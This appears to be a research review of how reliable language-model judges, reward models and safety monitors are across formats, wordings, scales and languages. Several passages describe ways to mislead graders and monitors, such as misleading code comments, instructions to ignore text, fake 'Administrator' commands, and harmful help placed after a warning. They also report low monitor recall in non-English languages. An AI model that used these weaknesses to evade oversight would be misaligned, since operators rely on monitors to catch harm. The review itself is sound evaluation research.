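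Using its own reference answer improved a judge's grading when the reference was right and usually worsened it when the reference was wrong. GPT-4o's κ rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on the questions it could answer and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. A model that cannot solve problems in an unfamiliar format will tend to write wrong references for them, so self-written references are a poor general fix for format gaps. The base-9 result is an unexplained exception.

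A model can write the reference, but someone has to check it. Krumdick and colleagues found that answers written by GPT-4o and verified by experts worked nearly as well as human ones. Unverified references are risky even in published benchmarks. Of the 40 questions from the existing benchmark, 15 came with a GPT-4-written reference that had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

When GPT-4o marked single answers as correct or incorrect without a reference, its κ was only 0.46 even on questions it had answered correctly. This is another example of the solve-to-judge gap, so a good solving score in one format is not enough to show that a model can grade reliably in that format.

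*JudgeBench* (2024) compared four models as solvers and as judges on the same 350 questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and picked the right one of two answers for 56.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% as a solver and 64.3% as a judge. *JudgeBench* interprets the similar scores as a high correlation between judging and solving. Similar scores are weak evidence of this, because a model could solve one set of questions and correctly judge a different set. The baselines also differ. A judge got credit only if it didn't contradict itself when the answers swapped places, so guessing independently each time would score 25%.

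The overall scores also hide a difference between subjects. All four models were better at judging than at solving in mathematics, but the reverse was true in coding. GPT-4o, for example, judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly in mathematics but solved only 58.9% of the problems, while in coding it judged 59.5% correctly and solved 73.8%. The judges could not run the code, and *JudgeBench* suggests that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot than errors in code.

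Models trained to reason have since overcome this weakness in coding. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, judged all 42 coding pairs correctly and 80.9% of pairs overall. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports a top overall score of 93.5% on the benchmark, achieved by Moonshot's Kimi K3. Familiar problems that judges failed in 2024 are therefore no longer a good guide to what current judges can do.

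Special training may also let a model grade better than its general ability would suggest. Llama 3.1 8B judged 40.9% of the *JudgeBench* pairs correctly, while a reward model built on it scored 62.3%. Some of that difference comes from the scoring, because a reward model scores each answer separately and its verdict cannot change with the order of the answers. Guessing would earn a reward model 50%, which is exactly what this one scored in coding.

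### When better solvers do not grade better

The link between how well a model solves problems and how well it grades answers depends on how hard the problems are. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, as both solvers and graders. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and the graders had no reference answers.

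Overall, better solvers were better graders. The correlation between solving and grading ability was above 0.9 for problems of medium difficulty but almost disappeared for hard ones. In mathematics, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) levelled off at about 65%, even for the strongest solvers. A developer could therefore switch to a better solver and see almost no improvement in grading on the hardest problems.

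As problems became harder, graders rejected more correct work, but the share of wrong answers they caught followed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues found that graders often worked out their own solution for comparison, as Chen and colleagues assume. Among the hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the grader's own solution. Krumdick and colleagues found the same risk when they explicitly asked for a reference.

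Graders caught a smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% from the stronger Qwen3 32B. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while stronger models carried an early mistake consistently through to the end, as in the base-10 solution to 75 + 48.

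Zhou and colleagues did not vary the notation, but their results suggest that graders would mostly reject correct answers if an unfamiliar notation only made a problem harder. If the notation also invited one particular mistake, as base 9 does, they would probably accept wrong answers too. Graders without a reference answer may often accept wrong answers whatever the notation. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala in which judges without a reference tended to give wrong answers too much credit.

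### Exams in physics and computer science

In tests on university work, even recent models grade some forms of answer much better than others. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with human markers to see whether each model ranked the work in the same order as the humans did. Average marks can hide a failure to do this. If five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, a marker who gives those marks in reverse order still gets the average and the spread exactly right.

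The rank correlation between the models' marks and human marks was above 0.83 for 1,400 scientific plots and above 0.6 for 1,922 structured questions, most of which had a definite answer. For 55 scripts of five short essays each, the correlation was close to zero. Showing the models example essays with marks brought their average mark closer to the human average but did not improve the ranking. Human marks are also less consistent for essays, and Yeadon and colleagues caution that an unreliable human benchmark limits what any comparison can establish.

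The essays, plots and structured questions covered different content and had different markers, so this is not strictly a format gap. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also wrote the answers to the structured questions, so students' answers might give different results. A stricter test would have models mark the same argument twice, once as numbered steps and once as continuous prose.

The physics study also tested grading with official solutions and with deliberately false ones. Official solutions reduced the models' errors and improved their ranking. False solutions made the marks less accurate, though the ranking held up. Yeadon and colleagues interpret the lost accuracy as deference to the reference. When Lee and colleagues swapped GPT-4o's references, it had the opposite fault, trusting them too little. Testing a grader only with correct references would reveal neither fault.

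In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), by Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, the graders marked students' code against a reference solution and a detailed marking scheme. On a computer vision exam with 570 students, Gemini 3 Flash differed from the average of two human graders by 1.64 marks out of 35, while the humans differed from each other by 2.61. That comparison favours the model because averaging two people's marks removes some of their noise. The model still did better than a single human grader in a fairer test.

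Removing the reference solution had no consistent effect. Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, marked 1.8 points too low with the reference and 3.3 points too high without it. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B became 3.1 points more accurate on the same exam without the reference, apparently because it had been penalising code that differed from it. On a second exam, in machine learning, removing the reference made almost no difference to Qwen's grading.

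Across 17 open models, performance on a computer vision exam did not predict performance on a machine learning exam. The correlation between the errors on the two exams was −0.07, even though both asked for code and Habibullah and colleagues used the same kind of prompt for each. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B was the least accurate model on the computer vision exam but statistically tied for the most accurate on the machine learning exam.

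## How wording, layout and answer scale change a verdict

A different layout or a rewording of the grader's instructions sometimes changes the verdict, even when the problem is in plain English, with ordinary digits and no unusual rule. Researchers first measured such effects in models solving problems rather than grading them, and they disagreed about how much came from the models and how much from the scoring.

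### Prompt layout and scoring rules

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the prompt layout for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks while keeping the questions the same. For example, they put a label such as "Passage:" in capitals, changed its separator, or numbered the options with Roman numerals instead of letters. For each task they calculated the spread, which is accuracy in the best layout minus accuracy in the worst.

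Across several versions of Llama 2 and Falcon, open models of the time, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random layouts per task was 7.5 points. The largest gap was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. Changing the layout could also reverse the ranking of two models. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 led the other by at least two points in one layout, it trailed by at least two points in another 14% of the time.

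These figures depend on how Sclar and colleagues scored the answers. They mostly compared the probabilities a model gave to each valid answer as its next word, and counted the question as right if the correct answer had the highest. A model about to write "The answer is B" gives most of its probability to "The", so its score depends on small differences between unlikely words. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked whether the output began with the correct answer, which would mark "The answer is B" as wrong, the spreads were even larger.

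Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that rigid scoring had caused much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% across templates under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash instead compared Gemma's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also varied less between templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

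Scoring by a program can be as steady as scoring by a model judge if the program accepts every correct form of an answer. On a mathematics benchmark where the program recognised equivalent expressions, Hua and colleagues found about the same small variation with either method.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. They conclude that templates have minimal impact, which is fair for a benchmark average, where gains and losses cancel out, but not for someone who asks a question once and acts on the answer.

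Newer models also change some of their answers when questions are rewritten. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied six kinds of rewriting to 500 multiple-choice questions. On questions that each model had originally answered correctly, Qwen3-32B got 8% of the rewrites wrong and Gemma 4 31B got 7% wrong. The net loss of accuracy may be smaller, because these figures leave out wrong answers that became right. The models also had to choose a letter immediately, without reasoning.

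In a separate set of questions, Hu and colleagues put the answer options in four orders. Of the 32 rewrites that led Qwen3-32B to a wrong answer in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. Qwen usually answered the same rewritten question correctly when the options moved, so its errors were not simply a failure to understand the new wording.

Most of the format gaps in earlier sections would remain under more lenient scoring. For example, 123 is the wrong answer to 75 + 48 in base 9, however a model phrases it. Scoring matters more for the results on points, commas and spaces, where part of the loss came from requiring answers to use the same punctuation as the question.

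### Seven ways to alter a school problem

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) compared several kinds of change to the same 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Language models and automatic checks filtered the altered problems, leaving 4,473 tests. The table shows how four models did. Except in the first row, the scores weight each test by the share of its characters that changed, so a 40% change counts twice as much as a 20% change.

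| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Longer, non-essential context | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
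| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| Problem made unanswerable | 69.5% | 66.2% | 70.9% | 76.8% |

The two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost less than three points from any change in wording or layout, or from added noise or context. GPT-4o mini handled paraphrases but not irrelevant sentences, and Phi-4 mini had the most trouble with misspellings.

All four models did worse when the problem came with conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake command from an "Administrator". Golsefid still counted only the original answer as correct. With the strongest instructions, accuracy fell below 80% of the baseline for every model.

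The correct response to an unanswerable problem was to point out what was wrong with it. When essential information was missing, the models did so 92% to 95% of the time. When the premise was impossible, o4-mini, Gemini and GPT-4o mini did so only 7% to 8% of the time, and Phi-4 mini 47%. Otherwise, the models did the arithmetic and gave a number. The prompt's request for a number may have encouraged this, but the models usually noticed missing information under the same prompt. GPT-4o mini graded all these responses, including its own, and Golsefid did not check its grades against human ones.

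Adding a command or an impossible premise to a text changes the task, so a model's failure in either case is not a format gap. Both failures still matter for graders, because the text being graded may contain instructions addressed to the grader or a fluent calculation based on a false premise.

### Rewriting the text that a reward model scores

A grader's verdict can depend on the form of the text it judges, the instructions it receives and the scale on which it answers. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the text's form by altering RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. A reward model is right if it gives the better response the higher score, so random guessing scores 50%. The study applied 28 changes that should leave the ranking the same and tested ten leading reward models from late 2024.

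Some changes imitated ordinary noise, such as typing errors or errors from converting text to speech and back. Others were deliberately misleading. One added the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one, although comments don't affect how a program runs. Another put a copy of the better response in the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it. Both kinds of change lowered accuracy, and the misleading ones often lowered it below 50%, meaning the reward model preferred the worse response more often than not.

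A reward model could get full marks on RewardBench's mathematics problems just by detecting a box around the final answer. Every correct solution puts its answer in a box typeset in LaTeX, and every wrong solution puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two styles, scores for correct solutions went down, scores for wrong ones went up, and accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Even 73% is well above chance, so the reward models were not relying on the box alone.

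The change closest to an unfamiliar notation was a cipher. Wu and colleagues encoded the prompt, left both responses in plain English, and explained the cipher with an example. They used rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and rot-2, which shifts each letter by two. Rot-13 is common on the internet and rot-2 is not, so comparing them tests familiarity, as comparing bases 8 and 9 does. However, the rot-2 prompt in their appendix describes a shift of 13 letters, while its example uses a shift of two. A low score with rot-2 could partly reflect this contradiction.

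The reward models' rankings also changed. Among the seven that output a score directly, the top model on the original test lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who picked that model for its RewardBench score might have done better with another.

### Training a reward model to ignore paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to fix the problem during training. A reward model normally learns to match a human score s for a response y to a prompt x. They added a paraphrase y′ of each response and trained the reward model r to minimise

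(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term penalises a score that differs from the human one. The second, weighted by α (usually 10), penalises giving the response and its paraphrase different scores. The table compares the result with ordinary training on the same data.

| Type of prompt | Ordinary training, original text | Ordinary training, altered text | Paraphrase training, original text | Paraphrase training, altered text |
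|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training roughly halved the drop in score between original and altered text on difficult chat prompts, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. About half of that reduction came from a lower score on the original text. On safety prompts, the reward model trained on paraphrases did worse on both versions, perhaps because the training data contained no examples specifically about safety.

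Still, training on paraphrases alone also helped the reward model handle quite different changes, such as added comments and instructions to ignore text. It also made the model more useful for choosing responses. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases, preferred the paraphrase-trained model's choice in up to 59% of cases.

This training is unlikely to close a format gap in which the reward model misinterprets the problem. The paraphrases are all in ordinary English, and the second term rewards consistency whether or not the score is right. That term would not penalize a reward model that scored 123 above the correct answer, 134, on a base-9 problem under every wording.

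### Rewording the instructions to a judge

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on a benchmark of 880 items in four tasks, rewording the instructions while keeping the judged text fixed. One prompt read "Is this statement factually correct?" and another read "Is the following statement accurate?", and both required a yes or no.

The Judge Sensitivity Score is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict under two wordings, so a high score means low sensitivity. It measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that gets every item wrong still scores 100% if its verdicts are the same under both wordings.

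A judge may also contradict itself when it receives the same prompt twice, because its output is partly random. To separate this noise from the effect of wording, Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated each prompt without changes and calculated

effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between identical prompts

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 79.2% when the wording changed, so rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points. The table gives the average effect for each task, leaving out judges that were too inconsistent on identical prompts.

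| Task | Possible answers | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Choose the response that people preferred | A or B | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | −3.4 points |

The 25 judges came from only eight developers, and models from the same developer tend to be similar. After accounting for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show an effect larger than two points only for coherence and factual statements. Two points was their threshold for practical importance, which they set after seeing the first judge's results.

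Subtracting the noise can make an erratic judge look robust. Suppose a judge says yes to an item 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other, so that its usual verdict reverses. Two answers to the same wording agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Answers to different wordings agree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. The calculated effect is only 4 points. In general, if p and q are the probabilities of each verdict under the two wordings, the effect for one item is

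−½ Σ (p − q)²

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. It reaches −100 points only if the judge always gives one answer under the first wording and a different one under the second.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's effect on coherence was only −5.4 points, far smaller than Haiku's, but its verdicts were less consistent than Haiku's. They matched only 67.0% of the time on identical prompts and 61.6% across wordings. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results from a judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

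The same thing happened when Haiku ran inside an agent program that sent it 50 items at a time. Its agreement on coherence fell to 68.4% for identical prompts and 56.0% for reworded ones. The calculated effect of rewording shrank from −20.6 to −12.4 points, although Haiku had become much less reliable. A developer should measure a judge's consistency in the system where it will run.

This benchmark replaces an earlier version that Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew. In that version the correct option always came first, so a judge that always chose A looked perfectly consistent. One of the prompts about factual statements also reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues had tested three judges from one developer and concluded that the task mattered more than the judge, but in the new version, which covers 25 judges, the two matter about equally.

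The new version includes no OpenAI model, and nobody independently checked that both instructions in each pair call for the same judgement. A judge could reasonably treat a statement as "accurate" but not quite "factually correct", so such differences in meaning may explain some of the measured effect.

### Five points, seven points or a hundred

Much of the large effect on coherence comes from the rating scale. A judge with five possible answers can give inconsistent answers in more ways than a judge with two. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the effect shrank from −18.1 to −7.4 points, which was still the largest of the four tasks. Most disagreements on the full scale were by a single point.

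Accuracy on the full scale was also low. The best judge matched the human coherence rating 45.2% of the time, while always answering 4 would have matched it 34.8% of the time. The human rating was the rounded average of three people's scores, so a one-point miss may not be a real mistake.

A broader comparison found that most choices of this kind make little difference on average. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. They combined three levels of prompt detail with four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the judges' average ratings differed from human ones by 0.11 points on average.

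Changing only the scale could move a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, mainly because the scale from −3 to 3 caused much larger errors than the others. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that 0 looks like a neutral rating, so a judge may give 0 to a harmless sentence that should get −3, which places it halfway up the toxicity scale. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the error.

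The finer scales, from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100, gave slightly smaller errors. This is compatible with the finding that more options produce more disagreement, because the disagreements can be small, as when a judge scores the same answer 71 and then 73. A developer who needs an average can therefore use a fine scale, but one who rejects every answer below a fixed score also needs to know how often a judge's scores for the same answer fall on both sides of that cutoff.

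Vaugrante and Hagendorff also asked the judges whether answers to 600 very difficult questions were correct, and gave them the right answers. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt. But this figure partly measures agreement among the judges, because for 553 of the questions the official verdict was the one that at least 90% of the judge designs gave. A mistake that nearly all of them made would have counted as correct.

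The prompt did affect which kind of error the judges made. Accepted wrong answers made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. The difference is small in absolute terms, from roughly 17 accepted wrong answers to 11, because an accuracy of 96.5% means about 21 errors in 600. It would matter more for a reward model, since training can exploit any kind of wrong answer that the reward model consistently accepts.

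Changing how detailed the prompt was changed 2.5% of verdicts overall and 17.5% of those on the 47 questions where the judges disagreed most. Some of this is probably noise, because changing how much a model reasoned also changed 2.0% of all verdicts and 13.5% of those on the disputed questions, with no effect on accuracy or the mix of errors. Switching to a different model changed more verdicts, 4.1% overall and 36.5% on the disputed questions.

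No model was the best judge under every design. GLM-5.3 came first under four of the toxicity designs and ninth of ten under two others. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by more than a third.

A plain average works less well if some judges use the scale differently. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, simulated judges that had become too harsh, too generous or reluctant to give extreme scores. With these distortions, a plain average explained up to 40% less of the variation in preferences, while a trained formula for combining the scores lost much less. The simulated judges still ranked the answers in the right order. Rescaling can't correct a judge that ranks the wrong answer above the right one, as GPT-4 usually did in base 9.

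### Why a rating and a label can disagree

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to find out why the answer scale affects the verdict. In one example, Gemma-3-12B gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity rating of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the prompt asked whether they were similar.

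These two answers are consistent if the judge requires at least a 4 for a "Yes". But it is unclear whether the model makes one judgement and expresses it in two ways, or makes a separate judgement for each prompt.

Feldhus and colleagues had five open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families judge grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, the sentiment of reviews, and which of two responses is better.

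The study began with pairs of equal-length prompts, one deserving a high rating and the other a low one. For each pair, it also included prompts that asked for a label, such as yes or no, about the same text.

Next they looked for the parts of the model that produce the difference in rating. Activation patching does this by copying a part's activations from one run into another and seeing whether the output changes. Testing every connection separately would take too long, so they estimated each connection's effect by multiplying the difference in the sender's activations between the two runs by the rating's sensitivity to the receiver's input. To check the result, they restored only the most important connections in a run on the low-rated prompt. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

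Feldhus and colleagues then compared the connections behind ratings with those behind labels. The two sets overlapped in the middle and later layers, and they call this overlap the "latent evaluator". The connections that belonged to only one set were mostly near the output. These "task formatters" turn the judgement into a number or a word. In Gemma-3-12B's grammar task, for example, they analysed 17 attention heads, which move information between words. Three served both formats, nine served only ratings and five served only labels.

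Switching off the evaluator destroyed the models' ability to rate. To check for other effects, Feldhus and colleagues tested general knowledge before and after, and compared the damage with that from switching off an equal number of random parts. In four models, switching off the evaluator did some damage, but usually less than switching off random parts. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% with the evaluator off, and to 20% with random parts off.

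The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose accuracy on the same questions fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after random removal. In this model, the parts used for judging are also important for recalling or checking facts, so they are not a separate judging system.

The last step tested whether the evaluator's output determines the label. Feldhus and colleagues copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt that deserved five stars into a prompt that would otherwise have received a negative label. The table shows how often the label became positive.

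| Model | Grammar | Does it follow? | Similarity | Reviews | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.7% | 4.0% | 5.1% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0% | 4.2% | Not available | 0% | 22.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 0.7% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 5.3% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, a judgement made for a rating prompt almost always carried over to a label, but in the other models it usually did not. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters, which may not work with a pattern of activations from another kind of prompt. They acknowledge that the pattern might instead be specific to ratings, which would mean the judgement is not fully shared. Pushing the activations along a single direction often changed the output where copying the whole pattern did not, which supports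 their explanation. The evidence for a shared judgement is strong in Qwen2.5-7B and suggestive in the rest.

If the judgement is shared, a developer can bypass the formatter and read the score directly from the activations. Feldhus and colleagues did this without human ratings, and on most combinations of model and task their scores were nearly as accurate as those from a probe trained on human ratings. On small sets of preference data, the scores beat the model's written answers in four of the five models. For reviews, which people already rate from one to five stars, averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, was simpler and worked better.

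This repair addresses the format of the answer, not the format of the problem. It assumes that the model judged the text correctly but expressed its judgement badly, much as the probes in an earlier section found number comparisons that models did not state. If a model misreads Tamil digits or carries at ten in base 9, its judgement is based on wrong information, and reading its output directly will reproduce the mistake. GPT-4's preference for base-10 solutions to base-9 sums was probably a mistake of this kind, because it usually held whichever solution came first.

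## Safety monitors on other languages and unfamiliar inputs

Like a grader, a monitor can misread text, but its mistakes are harder to notice. It receives a user's prompt, a model's response or a whole conversation, and returns either a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a score. If it returns a score, the operator chooses a threshold and blocks or reviews anything that scores above it. The monitor may be a general-purpose model with written instructions or a guard model trained on examples of safe and unsafe text.

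A monitor seldom has a reference answer, as a grader often does, and harmful conversations are much rarer than the wrong answers a grader marks. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a monitor has 40% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 40 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones. Reviewers of the flagged conversations will see the false alarms, but the 60 misses are among 98,961 conversations that nobody reads. If recall in one language fell to 10%, the operator would see only that the monitor flagged fewer conversations in that language, which would also happen if its speakers made fewer harmful requests.

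Safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a July brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. When a system is less safe outside English, the Forum considers it unclear whether the cause is the model, the classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, or both. It recommends testing the model and classifiers separately, and validating model judges in each language before relying on them.

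### A model judge and human reviewers in ten languages

In early 2025, government bodies from eight countries and the European Union compared a model judge with human reviewers. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, answered prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property, along with prompts written to override the models' instructions. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

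The judge disagreed with the reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was no more than 5% in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili. These rates are not fully comparable. For example, the Cantonese test left out the attempts to override instructions, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages.

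A disagreement rate is also a poor measure of recall, but the Japanese team published full counts for 400 prompts, from which recall can be calculated. For one model, reviewers found 81 answers unacceptable and the judge flagged 41 of them, a recall of 51%. For the other model, it flagged 11 of 30, or 37%. It flagged none of the two models' 689 acceptable answers. On the second model's answers, the judge therefore agreed with the reviewers 95% of the time while missing almost two-thirds of the unacceptable ones. Its true recall may be lower, because the reviewers could see its verdicts and may have deferred to them.

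Poor reading of Japanese can't explain all of these misses, since the tested models often replied to Japanese prompts in English. Across the exercise, the judge's most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test requires and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the reviewer thought the detail encouraged the test.

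The judge made the same mistake in English. It may have made it more often in other languages because it had more opportunities to. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the tested models sometimes followed a warning with partial instructions for doing harm. A judge can therefore make more errors in a language even if it understands that language as well as English. Other errors do suggest poor comprehension. In Kiswahili, the judge failed to recognise an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal.

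Few studies allow such a close look at a judge's errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used model judges in several languages or in languages with little training text. It found that researchers tended to trust the judges too much, and that only one paper combined the verdicts of several judges.

Even a paper that checks its judge against human reviewers may report only a single agreement figure for all languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) gives a κ of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and human reviewers across 12 South Asian languages, so agreement could have been poor in some of them. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares two judges by language. Of about 315 Swahili answers, GPT-4o judged 129 unsafe and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 133 unsafe. The two judges may still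 have flagged different answers, and even where they agreed, both could be wrong.

### Guard models in African languages

Guard models have larger gaps between languages than the best general-purpose models. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) wrote safe and unsafe prompts about situations in African countries and tested models on them in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Native speakers corrected the machine translations and labelled the prompts.

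The main measure was weighted F1. For one label, F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the "safe" and "unsafe" labels, weighting each by how common the label is. About half the prompts were unsafe, so random guessing would score about 50%, and a guard that never flagged anything would score about 33%.

Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less in the African languages, hardly better than guessing. General-purpose models offered through an API mostly did well, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in them than in English. The best open model, a version of Qwen3.5 9B adapted to African languages, reached 90.6%. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), another benchmark for African languages, also found that scores were highest in English and called the English scores a deceptive ceiling.

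Meta's Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guards tended to flag safe ones. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), one possible cause of false alarms is that a guard can learn to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. That can't be the main cause here, because nine of the ten languages normally use the Latin alphabet.

Model size was not the main obstacle either. Azime and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter model on similar prompts, and it was competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, a guard model more than 30 times as large. However, the small model had an advantage because its training data was built the same way as the test.

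A monitor can also fail to return any verdict. When Azime and colleagues tested several general-purpose models as judges, up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked, apparently because the judges' own safeguards reacted to the text. An operator then has to choose between letting the text through, which may miss unsafe content, and blocking it, which could produce many false alarms.

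An answer without harmful content is not always evidence of a working safeguard. In answers judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, models often failed to help with a harmful request in an African language only because their answer was incoherent or incomplete. If a monitor counts such answers as refusals, the model will look safer than it is, and a later version that writes the language better may start giving real help.

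### Poor reading or different rules?

A monitor may understand a text and still apply the wrong standard. Canadian reviewers in the joint exercise pointed out that a request for the full text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, intended as a test of copyright protection, was harmless in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. People applying the same standard can also disagree. When a model gave similar answers in French and English about disabling copyright protection, the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, but the English reviewer did not.

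The *AfriGuard* comparison largely isolates language, because the English prompts describe the same African situations as the translated ones. A guard that doesn't know the local context should have trouble with both versions, so a difference in its performance between them comes mainly from the language or the translation.

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the other factor with a benchmark built from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI. They wrote the prompts directly in each source's language, covering 13 language settings. Some unsafe prompts break a rule openly, and others disguise the same aim as a professional or bureaucratic enquiry. The table gives recall, followed by the false-alarm rate on matching safe texts.

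| Guard model | Open violations | Disguised violations | Models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% / 3% | 3% / 1% | 5% / 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% / 22% | 21% / 2% | 24% / 17% |
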